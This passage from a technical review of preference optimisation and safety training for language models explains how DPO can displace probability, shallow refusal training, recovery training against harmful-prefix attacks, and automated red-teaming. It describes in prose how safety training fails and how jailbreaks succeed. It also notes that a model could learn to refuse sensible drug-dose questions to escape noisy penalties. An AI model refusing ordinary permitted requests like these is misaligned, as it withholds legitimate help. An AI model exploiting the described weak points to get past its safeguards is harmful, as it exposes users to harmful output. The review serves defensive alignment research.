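To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland trained six models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public collections. They tracked the probabilities of many responses to 500 of the prompts, including the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. None of these probabilities rose during DPO. Ren and Sutherland also built a sequence by taking the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response, and its log-probability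 did rise, from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Such a sequence may not make sense as a reply. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives examples of trained models that repeat the same phrase over and over.

### Why the preferred response can fall

Razin and colleagues found a gap in the squeezing explanation of these results: when the preferred and rejected tokens compete at the same position, the side effects of the two pushes cancel. In the four-token example, raising B pushes its logit up directly and also lowers every logit in proportion to its token's probability. Suppressing D pushes its logit down directly and raises every logit by those same amounts, so only the direct pushes remain. With a step of size 1, B's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and B's probability rises from 0.15 to 0.33. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting, where training changes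 only the final layer, the preferred token never loses probability.

Ren accepts the objection but argues that the cancellation fails in longer responses. If the preferred reply begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", the two share a context only up to the first token that differs. After that, training lowers the probability of the rejected reply's tokens in contexts where it raises no preferred token to offset the change. Each update also slightly affects other prompts, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them, and thousands of small shifts toward the most likely tokens add up. In a test with a 16-token vocabulary and random pairs of sequences, training on both sides of each pair still made the distributions more concentrated.

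Razin and colleagues give an explanation that applies even to one-word replies. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, h. Each token has its own vector, w, and its logit is the dot product w · h. Training changes h as well as the token vectors, and DPO moves h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This raises the logit of every token whose vector lies along that direction, regardless of the token's meaning.

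An invented example with two-number vectors shows how this can go wrong. Let "No" be (3, 1), "Never" be (3, 0) and "Yes" be (−3, 2). The first number separates negative answers from positive ones, but it cancels when "Never" is subtracted from "No", leaving (0, 1). Moving h by one unit in this direction raises the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Yes" by 2. If "No" starts with probability 0.85, "Never" with 0.10 and "Yes" with 0.05, then after four units "No" has fallen to 0.24 and "Yes" has risen to 0.76. The DPO loss has improved throughout, because the probability of "No" has kept rising relative to that of "Never".

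### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model would make a given statement, each with a one-word answer. The statements paired with "No" expressed the undesirable view that the ends justify the means. After a short round of ordinary fine-tuning, they trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of words. They discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step, to rule out unstable training as an explanation.

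When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the largest drop in the probability of "No" was from 0.85 to 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers in all eight remaining runs. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that gained included "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Pairs with opposite meanings were less of a problem. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but that probability went to other spellings of the same word, such as lowercase "yes".

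The reversals of meaning were mostly temporary. By step 25, OLMo-1B's probability had moved from "Yes" to a lower-case "no", and by step 100 nearly all of it was on variants of "no". In Llama-3-8B, "Sure" had recovered by then in every retained run. The effect was also weaker in Gemma-2B, where "No" fell only from 0.65 to 0.44 and words of agreement were among the top gainers in only a few runs. The experiment shows that displacement needs neither long responses nor many training examples, but it doesn't show that a model trained for longer will settle on the opposite answer.

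### The refusal experiment

The same researchers then tried to make two safety-trained chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They took 435 requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse, and used 85% of them for training. Each model generated two responses per request. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, a reward model ranked them.

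One pass of DPO made the models refuse less often, the opposite of the intended effect. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out test requests. Refusal was the only training goal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop. In one example, Llama had originally produced two refusals to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

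The likely cause is the way the pairs were made. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so training contrasted one refusal with another, much like "No" with "Never". If about 74.4% of Llama's sampled responses were refusals, then at most about 9% of its pairs contained one refusal and one harmful answer. The problem gets worse as a model gets safer. If a response to some prompt is harmful with probability h, a pair of samples contains exactly one harmful response with probability 2h(1 − h). At h = 10⁻⁶, that is about two pairs in a million, and nearly all the others train the model away from a good answer.

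The researchers chose a fairly aggressive setting, the largest learning rate at which the training loss still fell. They don't claim that DPO always has this effect, and they note that developers have used it successfully to align many models.

### Measuring the similarity of a pair

To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues devised the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

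CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. The formula simplifies a result about how fast the preferred response's log-probability changes during training. In the full result, each product of embeddings has its own coefficient. The researchers found that these coefficients are mostly positive in practice and set them all to one.

The CHES score was tested on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two general collections of preference pairs. For each model, the pairs were ranked by score, and a separate copy of the model was trained on each group of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred responses gained probability. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison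 of only the final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

The raw score is biased toward pairs with a long rejected response, because nearly all products of hidden embeddings are positive and a longer response adds more of them. For the refusal data, the researchers therefore divided by the response lengths. Pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers then tended to score higher than mixed pairs. Training on either kind of matched pair alone lowered the refusal rate.

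### Filtering and supervised terms

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies on the refusal task. The first kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The second added a supervised term, the next-token loss on the preferred response. The third replaced the pairs with human-labelled ones that each paired a refusal with a harmful answer. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses in the training set.

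| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on lowest-CHES 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the supervised term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

Filtering worked better than the supervised term, even though the researchers had tuned that term's strength to maximize the refusal rate. Yet the preferred responses still lost a great deal of probability after filtering. That probability must have gone largely to other refusals, so the displacement was benign. A developer who monitors only the preferred response's probability would therefore rank these remedies in the wrong order. For safety, the total probability of harmful responses matters more than the probability of any one refusal.

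The filtered set contained 5% of roughly 370 training pairs, or about 18. This is fewer than one batch of 32, so this model also received much less training. Less training alone would not explain a rise in refusals, but with so few pairs, it is unclear how well filtering works on a larger scale. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept. This is consistent with Llama's data, which could have contained only a small number of mixed pairs.

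*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and orders the training as a curriculum. On Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback, it outperformed two versions of DPO that add a term to counter displacement, which in one version is the supervised term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps similar pairs, arguing that they carry useful local information even when a DPO-style loss on them does damage. Both papers are concerned with general response quality, where a slightly better answer is worth learning from. If the aim is only to suppress harm, a model has much less to learn from a pair of acceptable refusals.

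### Limiting the push on easy negatives

Other remedies weaken the push on responses that are already unlikely under the model, often called easy negatives. DPO's own weight, β(1 − a), does this too slowly. In the earlier example, it fell only to 77% of its starting value while the rejected response became 1,000 times less likely.

In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected response's part of the loss by an additional "cooling weight" that approaches zero when the response's average log-probability per token falls well below a chosen floor. They combined this with a gentler round of supervised training and tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that handles images and text. The model scored 142.6 on COCO, an image-captioning test, compared with 136.9 for ordinary DPO, and 74.6% on the MMMU question set, compared with 71.1%. Neither test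 measures harm. Because the floor applies to the average per token, the method would still push down strongly on a rare response made of ordinary words, but it would stop suppressing a response made of unusual words, however harmful, once that average was low enough.

Ren and Sutherland made the rejected responses more likely before DPO began by including them in the supervised training. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of a model trained the usual way in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The rejected responses in their data were mostly reasonable answers. If the rejected responses were harmful, the same procedure would first train the model to produce them.

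In reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, strengthen the push against a token from a wrong answer when that token is the model's top choice, and leave the push on unlikely tokens unchanged. Suppressing the top choice spreads probability across the other tokens. In the original four-token example, one gradient-ascent step on A lowers its probability from 0.80 to 0.74, and B, C and D all gain. Together with a change to how the model learns from correct answers, the stronger push helped Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models solve more mathematics problems, both on the first try and when allowed many attempts. The researchers did not test the method on harmful text.

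Weakening the negative push too much may hurt generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that the push on rejected responses has little effect on the model's behaviour on familiar data but begins to shape its behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training. This may be part of the reason that DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

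### Later evidence

Papers from 2026 widely report displacement but attribute it to different causes. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) connects it to a few outlier tokens and to DPO's failure to account for responses outside the training pairs. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to the push against rejected responses, which amplifies errors in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

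*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) attributes displacement partly to the KL penalty from which DPO is derived. For a response whose probability is t times its reference value, this penalty contributes t log t, which is lowest at t = 0.37 (about 1/e). The paper proves that a loss can resist displacement only if the corresponding function is lowest at t = 1 or above. Its proposed loss, SquaredPO, meets this condition and reduced displacement in tests, but the paper does not prove that the condition is sufficient.

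Not every reported case meets Razin and colleagues' definition. *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, reports that under DPO the preferred response's implicit reward, β log(p/p_ref), rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected response's fell to −25. A value of +2 means that the preferred response was still more likely than at the start of training, under the reference model.

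## What changes when the loss judges a whole response instead of each token?

Losses that target a single unwanted token require someone to mark that token. No single token is a sensible choice when the harm lies in a whole sentence, as in Gemini's message to the student. Giving the whole response one score avoids this choice, but it also changes the size of the gradient and how it is distributed across tokens.

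### The probability of a whole response

Let P be the probability of a complete harmful response. The unlikelihood loss on that response is −log(1 − P), and its gradient is P/(1 − P) times the gradient of log P. A response of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has P = 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. With a learning rate of 1, one step lowers each token's logit by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, whereas token-level unlikelihood would lower it by 0.5. AdamW's rescaling of gradients doesn't help, because the constant it adds to the divisor, typically 10⁻⁸, is far larger than the gradient.

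The tiny gradient is proportional to one response's contribution to the harm rate, since eliminating that response would lower the rate by only 10⁻¹⁵. But harmful text comes in far more versions than any training set could list. If 10¹² harmful responses each have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, their total probability is 10⁻³, so one response in a thousand is harmful.

Gradient ascent keeps its full strength on long text because it minimises log P, and the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

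log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

Gradient ascent on a whole response is the same as gradient ascent on each of its tokens. It pushes at least as hard on a response the model would never produce as on one of the same length the model often produces, so someone has to choose the responses well.

### Expected harm

A better objective adds up the probability of all harmful responses. Let c(y) be 1 if response y is harmful and 0 if it is not. For a given prompt, the chance of a harmful response is

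h = Σ p(y) c(y)

and its gradient is

∇h = Σ p(y) c(y) ∇ log p(y)

where both sums run over every possible response. A program can't compute these sums, but it can sample responses from the model and average c(y) ∇ log p(y) over them, which gives the right gradient on average. Any particular response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ will almost never turn up. With 10¹² of them, though, about one sample in a thousand is harmful, and it contributes a gradient of ordinary size. The factor P, which made the unlikelihood loss useless on a whole response, has become the chance of drawing that response.

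This is the policy gradient with a reward of −c(y). *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the KL-penalised reward objective, which has the same form with a reward model's score in place of −c(y), and then modifies it. A developer could also minimise −log(1 − h), which applies the unlikelihood loss to the total probability of harm. Its gradient is ∇h divided by 1 − h, so minimising it is nearly the same as minimising h when harm is rare, but its gradient is larger when most responses to a prompt are harmful.

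### One score for every token

The gradient of log p(y) is a sum over the tokens of the response, and a policy gradient multiplies every term by the same score. If one sentence of a long answer is harmful, the words in the other sentences receive the same penalty. The gradient on a token's own logit is the penalty times 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, so it is largest for the least likely tokens, whether or not they are related to the harm. Credit assignment is the task of working out which parts of a response contributed to its score.

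With unlimited samples the unfair penalties would cancel. Let s be the text so far, C(s) the chance that the finished response will be harmful, and C(s, v) that chance once the model has added token v. The gradient of h with respect to the logit of v is

P(s) · p(v | s) · ( C(s, v) − C(s) )

where P(s) is the probability of reaching s. A token that leaves the chance of harm unchanged has C(s, v) = C(s), so its average push is zero.

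A real batch contains few harmful samples, so the cancellation is incomplete. Suppose every response opens with either "Well" or "So", each with probability 0.5, and the choice doesn't affect what follows. Suppose also that each harmful response contains a later word that makes it harmful, and that the model assigns this word probability 0.5. If a batch contains one harmful response and it opens with "Well", training lowers the logits of "Well" and the harmful word by the same 0.5. With 100 harmful responses, the harmful word gets a total push of 50. "Well" gets pushes in both directions, because a harmful response that opens with "So" raises its logit, and these typically leave a remainder of about 5. The error shrinks relative to the signal as one over the square root of the number of harmful samples. Credit assignment is therefore hardest for rare harms, because they have the fewest samples.

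GRPO compares several responses to one prompt and penalizes a failed response more heavily when failures are rarer in the group. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the reward is 1 or 0 and a share g of the group earns 1, every token of a failed response gets the score −√(g/(1 − g)), and every token of a successful one gets √((1 − g)/g). If one response in eight is harmful and earns 0, each of its tokens gets −2.65 and each token of the others gets +0.38. If one in 64 is harmful, the scores are −7.9 and +0.13. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards keeps the successes from outweighing a rare failure, but it also increases the penalty on every harmless word in the failed response.

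### Sequence-level unlikelihood

Sequence-level unlikelihood is the version of Welleck and colleagues' loss that works on the model's own continuations. A program finds every token in a continuation that belongs to a repeated phrase, and training applies the unlikelihood loss to those tokens. Despite its name, this method penalizes individual tokens instead of giving the whole response a single score.

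When the loss penalizes continuations sampled from the model, it acts in the situations where the model goes wrong. Ordinary training only shows the model text that people wrote, so a penalty on that text can't correct what the model does after its own mistakes. Generating text is slow, but fewer than 1,500 training updates, mixed equally with ordinary ones, were enough to reduce repetition substantially.

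A program can find repeated phrases with a simple rule, but no such rule exists for abuse or dangerous advice. Welleck and colleagues also tried penalising random tokens of the continuation, which helped, but less than penalising the repeated ones. Applying the loss to every token of a harmful response would be a similar compromise, and would distribute the penalty in nearly the opposite way to a policy gradient. The table shows the push on each logit for a harmful response of three tokens.

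| Loss | Token with p = 0.99 | Token with p = 0.5 | Token with p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood on every token | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Policy gradient, when the model samples this response | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Unlikelihood on the whole response | 0.00005 | 0.0025 | 0.0049 |

An unlikelihood loss on every token mostly penalizes tokens that were predictable from the preceding ones, while the policy gradient mostly penalizes surprising tokens. If the harm began when the model sampled an unlikely token and then continued predictably, the policy gradient puts more of the penalty on that unlikely token.

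### Sparing the correct steps of a wrong answer

The best evidence on unfair penalties comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Deng and colleagues took three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, sampled eight answers to each problem, and kept only the problems that got both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they started from the original model, made a single GRPO update, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answers changed. On many problems the log-probability barely rose, and on some it fell. When they repeated the update without the penalties on wrong answers, the gains were often several times as large.

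Gains were smallest on problems where wrong answers were nearly right, or where right answers were in the wrong format. One question asked how many odd primes are below 30. A wrong answer listed all the primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight numbers instead of nine. GRPO penalised the correct list of primes as much as the mistake.

When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without the penalties, its average score on five mathematics tests was 39.8%, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. They instead reduced the penalty on selected tokens. To choose them, they scored each token in a wrong answer by multiplying its hidden embedding with those of the tokens in the right answers, weighting each product by how similar the model's prediction errors were at the two positions, and adding up the results. Penalising a token with a high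 score will also lower the probability of the right answers. The reasoning resembles that behind the CHES score, but it is used to select individual tokens rather than preference pairs. In the example about primes, the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

In the single-update test, sparing these tokens raised the probability of right answers much more than sparing the same number of random tokens. In five comparisons using full training, the average test score was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with GRPO. The 2.4-point gain, for a model with 3 billion parameters, is less reliable than it looks because it comes mostly from one test, where the score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. Scores on that test move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests it has about 40 questions, so the difference is about five questions. The same model did slightly worse on two larger tests.

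*TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) chooses which tokens to penalise with a rule that takes less compute. The method trains on problems without known answers, treating the most common answer as correct. In each response that disagrees with that answer, it penalises only half the tokens, choosing those to which the model gave low probability where its predictions were otherwise fairly certain. For Qwen3-1.7B, penalising all the tokens instead lowered the scores on three mathematics competitions from 46.5% to 45.4%, from 31.6% to 29.5% and from 54.7% to 50.0%. Selection matters more in TTPO than in ordinary GRPO because TTPO trains on the agreeing responses with a different loss. In GRPO, rewards for correct steps in right responses offset some of the unfair penalties for the same steps in wrong ones.

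Neither paper tested harmful text. Their findings are most relevant when a harmful response differs from a good one in a single sentence, such as a useful answer that ends in an insult. They are less relevant when the model should refuse a request, because a refusal and a harmful answer share little text, so penalizing the harmful answer damages fewer correct steps. TTPO's selection rule would also work poorly for confident errors, since it spares tokens that the model considered highly probable.

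### Dividing the score among sentences

Chen and colleagues, who work with preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness, argue that splitting a score as finely as possible can make training worse. People judge a response, or perhaps a sentence, so a reward model trained on their judgments contains little information about single tokens. Token scores extracted from it will be partly noise.

The method first divides the response's score among its sentences. It replaces each sentence with several alternatives and records how the reward model's score and the sentence's internal representation change. It uses these changes to estimate how much each sentence affects the score, then applies a formula from bargaining theory to turn the estimates into shares that add up to the original score. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

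GPT-4o-mini compared answers from Gemma-2-9B trained with this method with answers from other versions. The full method won about 53% of comparisons with ordinary single-score training and lost 36.5%. It won 54.5% and lost 35.4% against a version that stopped at sentences, and won about 49% and lost 41.6% against a version that weighted only tokens. By this measure, the token-only version came closer to the full method than the sentence-only version did, which doesn't support the idea that sentences are the better unit. Stability is a stronger argument for sentences, because the token-only version was more likely to go wrong early on under aggressive training settings.

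All of these figures are preference rates, and a response can win a comparison without being less likely to cause harm. The design also has a drawback for suppressing harm, because every share is positive and a negative score for the whole response therefore penalizes every sentence. The formula spreads the score to keep any one sentence from dominating, but if only one sentence is abusive, nearly all the penalty should fall on that sentence.

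### Why safety training acts on the first few tokens

Even when a model is trained on complete safe responses, the training can affect little beyond the opening words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training changes a model's probabilities mainly at the first few positions of a response and leaves later positions close to those of the pretrained model. They call this shallow safety alignment. A model can satisfy its training by learning to open with a refusal, because even a pretrained model will usually continue a refusal once it has begun. If a response doesn't open with a refusal, little of what the model learned applies to the rest.

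In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the KL divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later on. They attribute this drop to a training signal that weakens over the course of a response, partly because later tokens have fewer predictions after them to influence.

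*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact explanation, based on what it calls autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue in whatever direction its text has already taken. The next-token loss pushes a token's logit up by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. Later in the refusal, when each next word has a probability of 0.98, the push is only 0.02. Lyu and colleagues prove that if every token after some position has a probability above 1 − δ, those later positions contribute at most on the order of √δ to the gradient, in both supervised training and DPO. Over a limited number of small steps, the model's predictions at those positions therefore stay close to where they began.

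Their measurements support only a looser version of this. They tested pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at roughly 0.5, well below the near-certainty that the proof assumes. At p = 0.5 the push is still 0.5, and a long response contains many such positions.

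Averaging over examples may explain why the later positions change so little anyway. For a given context, the average gradient of the next-token loss is the difference between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training data. Suppose half the refusals in the data continue "I can't help with" with "that" and half with "this". If the model already gives each word a probability of 0.5, each example still produces a gradient of size 0.5, but these gradients average to zero. The later positions can therefore change little even when their tokens are uncertain, as long as the pretrained model already continues refusals much as the training data do.

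Supervised refusal training also leaves out contexts in which the model has already begun a harmful answer. Every later token it trains on follows the beginning of a refusal, and no example switches from a harmful answer to a refusal, so the loss has no term for what the model should do partway through a harmful answer. DPO includes harmful answers as rejected responses and makes their tokens less likely, but it doesn't provide a refusal for the model to switch to partway through.

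This matters for rare harm as well as for deliberate misuse. Suppose random sampling takes a model past its usual refusal in one of every 10,000 responses to some request, and 80% of those responses are harmful. The harm rate on that request is 8 × 10⁻⁵. Shallow training can lower only the one-in-10,000 rate. Lowering the 80% to 5% would reduce the harm rate to 5 × 10⁻⁶, even if the model opened its responses exactly as before.

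### Training recovery later in a response

Qi and colleagues address this by changing the training contexts. They show the model a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, then apply the ordinary next-token loss to a refusal that follows. The loss is still token-level, but its gradient is strong because the refusal has a low probability under the pretrained model in this context.

Lyu and colleagues extend the idea to any point in a response. They insert a stretch of harmful text at 32 random positions in a refusal. At each position, they compare the model's average log-probability per token for continuing the harmful text with that for returning to refusing. They then train the model to refuse from the worst of the 32 positions. Ordinary instructions get half the weight in the total loss, to keep the model generally useful.

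The experiment measured how often Llama-2-7B-Chat, after further training of each kind, continued harmfully from 25 or 100 tokens of harmful text. This text was placed either at the start of the response or partway through a refusal.

| Further training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Partway, 25 tokens | Partway, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
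| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery at any point | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Both kinds of recovery training worked far better than further training on ordinary refusals, and each worked best in the situation used in its training. The same held for Gemma-2-9B, where training to recover at any point did worse than training to recover from the start when the harmful text came first (13.8% compared with 7.1% at 25 tokens). Training to recover at any point also helped against four automated methods of finding jailbreaks, reducing the success rate of the most effective one from 34.5% with the original Llama-2-7B-Chat to 2.5%.

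Bach and colleagues instead apply a penalty to selected tokens. At each position, they find the 100 tokens whose logits in the pretrained model most exceed those in the safety-trained one. Most of these "base-favored" tokens are punctuation, formatting and common words. Bach and colleagues take them as a sign of unfinished training, which is doubtful because probabilities add to one, so some tokens must lose probability wherever training has changed anything. The tokens are more useful for controlling behaviour. When they lowered these tokens' logits during generation, in proportion to the difference between the two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued a short harmful opening in 0.2% of tests, down from 47.5%.

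To build this into the model, they penalise the squares of the same tokens' logits in harmful contexts. At the same time, they train the model to imitate a teacher whose logits are 1.2 times those of the safety-trained model minus 0.2 times those of the pretrained one, which exaggerates the effect of safety training. The rate of harmful continuations fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Scores on five tests of general ability changed by at most 1.2 points. On Llama-2-7B-Chat the rate fell from 23.0% to 0.5%, but the more elaborate loss added little there, since the data that Qi and colleagues proposed brought it to 0.8%. Another drawback is that the penalty on squared logits pulls each logit toward zero and therefore raises any that are negative.

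The two papers' rates aren't comparable, even for the same model, because the requests and the harmful openings differ. In both papers, the harmful text was also inserted into the response rather than generated by the model. A model that produces harmful text by chance will write a different opening, which may be easier or harder to recover from. Recovery also helps only with harms that take time to complete. It can cut short dangerous instructions, but an insult or a threat is complete within a sentence, before the model can recover.

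### Protecting selected tokens

If the effect of safety training depends on a few words, later training might preserve it by protecting those words. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for them by comparing the safety-trained and pretrained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on refusals of harmful requests. They selected the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most on average. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide", "but" and a comma, so refusals, like insults, depend on ordinary words.

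Adding 5 to the logits of these tokens at every step lowered the pretrained model's rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking the tokens raised it to 41.5%. Doing the same to random tokens changed almost nothing. The first result partly reflects the size of the intervention, since adding 5 to a logit multiplies the token's odds against an unboosted token by about 148. A boost that large might also make the model refuse harmless requests, which this test didn't include.

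Their training method, PACT, is for developers who adapt a safe model to a new task with data that may contain harmful examples. It adds a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions for the 50 tokens close to those of the original model and leaves other tokens mostly unconstrained. In one test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles, using 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. After plain fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 95.0% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, and its accuracy on the news task was 89.9%. With PACT, it gave harmful answers to 13.5% of the requests, and its accuracy was 89.1%.

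The choice of tokens explains only a small part of this. A KL penalty on the whole vocabulary already brought the rate down to 73.0%, and restricting it to the 50 tokens gave 69.0%. Giving more weight to the most important of them gave 51.5%. The largest gain came from a change to the reference model's predictions, which lowered the rate to 10.5%. (A last adjustment, which limits that change to the early part of a response, raised it again to 13.5%.)

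PACT addresses autoregressive consistency in the reference model itself. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the reference model receives the harmful request and the answer so far, and it too becomes more likely to continue that answer. A penalty for departing from its predictions then keeps the model in training close to the harmful continuation. PACT mixes in predictions that the reference model makes from the answer without the request, and gives them more weight when the model in training seems uncertain how to refuse. An ordinary KL penalty has the same weakness wherever the reference model would itself continue harmfully.

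*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 50 tokens to make a model safer. The teacher is a copy of the model with a fixed vector added to its internal activations, which makes it refuse every request. The student writes its own responses to 100 harmful requests, and at each position training moves its probabilities for the 50 tokens toward the teacher's. This combines the advantages of sampled responses with a separate signal at every token, so training doesn't have to divide a single score among the tokens.

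On seven safety tests, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 2.87% to 0.91% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with hardly any change in general ability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct it fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%, possibly because the Llama models were trained at a tenth of the learning rate. These figures come from greedy decoding, which misses most of the harm in improbable responses. However, the method also had the lowest rates on the Qwen models when responses were sampled at random.

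The restricted penalty also has a mathematical flaw. As with the KL penalty behind DPO, each token's term is lowest when the student's probability is about 37% of the teacher's. A full KL divergence is still lowest when the two models match, because the probabilities of all tokens must add to one. The restricted penalty sums over only 50 tokens, so it is lowest when the student gives each refusal token about 37% of the teacher's probability and leaves the rest to tokens the penalty ignores, including those that would begin a harmful answer.

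## How can training work with very few harmful examples?

Most of the objectives described so far need responses that a person or a program has labelled as harmful. When harm is rare, even an accurate classifier attaches that label mostly to harmless text. Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier is right 99% of the time on harmful and harmless responses alike. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged response is really harmful is

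(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. A million responses would include 100 harmful ones. The classifier would flag 99 of these, along with 9,999 harmless responses.

The effect of penalising false alarms depends on which harmless responses the classifier flags. If it flagged them at random, reinforcement learning could still work. Harmless responses would lose 0.01 points on average and harmful ones 0.99, so the training signal would be noisy but would still favour harmless text. But real classifiers make systematic mistakes. Suppose all the false alarms were sensible answers about drug doses. They would account for 99% of the total penalty, and the model could avoid nearly all of it by refusing to discuss drug doses, without becoming any less likely to produce harmful responses.

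People can check the flagged responses, reading about 102 for each harmful one they find instead of 10,000. If a second classifier's mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, using both would leave 98 harmful responses and only 100 false alarms, but classifiers trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Another approach is to raise the proportion of harmful candidates before labeling. If one candidate in 30 were harmful, 77% of the first classifier's flags would be correct.

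### Where negative examples come from

Users often discover rare failures only after a model's release, according to *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. User reports come from real conversations, so they can include failures that no tester imagined. But they miss harm that users don't recognise, such as plausible but dangerous medical advice, and harm that users wanted, since someone who asked for dangerous instructions has no reason to complain.

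Human red-teamers search for failures on purpose. This is much faster than waiting for failures to appear by chance, but red-teamers look for the problems they can think of. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes the same limit in human-written tests, which cover only risks that somebody has already thought of.

Automated red-teaming uses one model to write prompts that might make another model fail. It can make far more attempts than people can, but removing a model's safety training doesn't make it good at writing such prompts. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these uncensored models as attackers against GPT-4.1. The uncensored models obtained harmful answers to between 11.5% and 55.0% of the requests in HarmBench, while attackers trained for the task succeeded on 69.5% to 91.0%. But rewarding an attacker for obtaining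 answers to forbidden requests does little to train it to find other failures, such as an unprompted insult during homework help.

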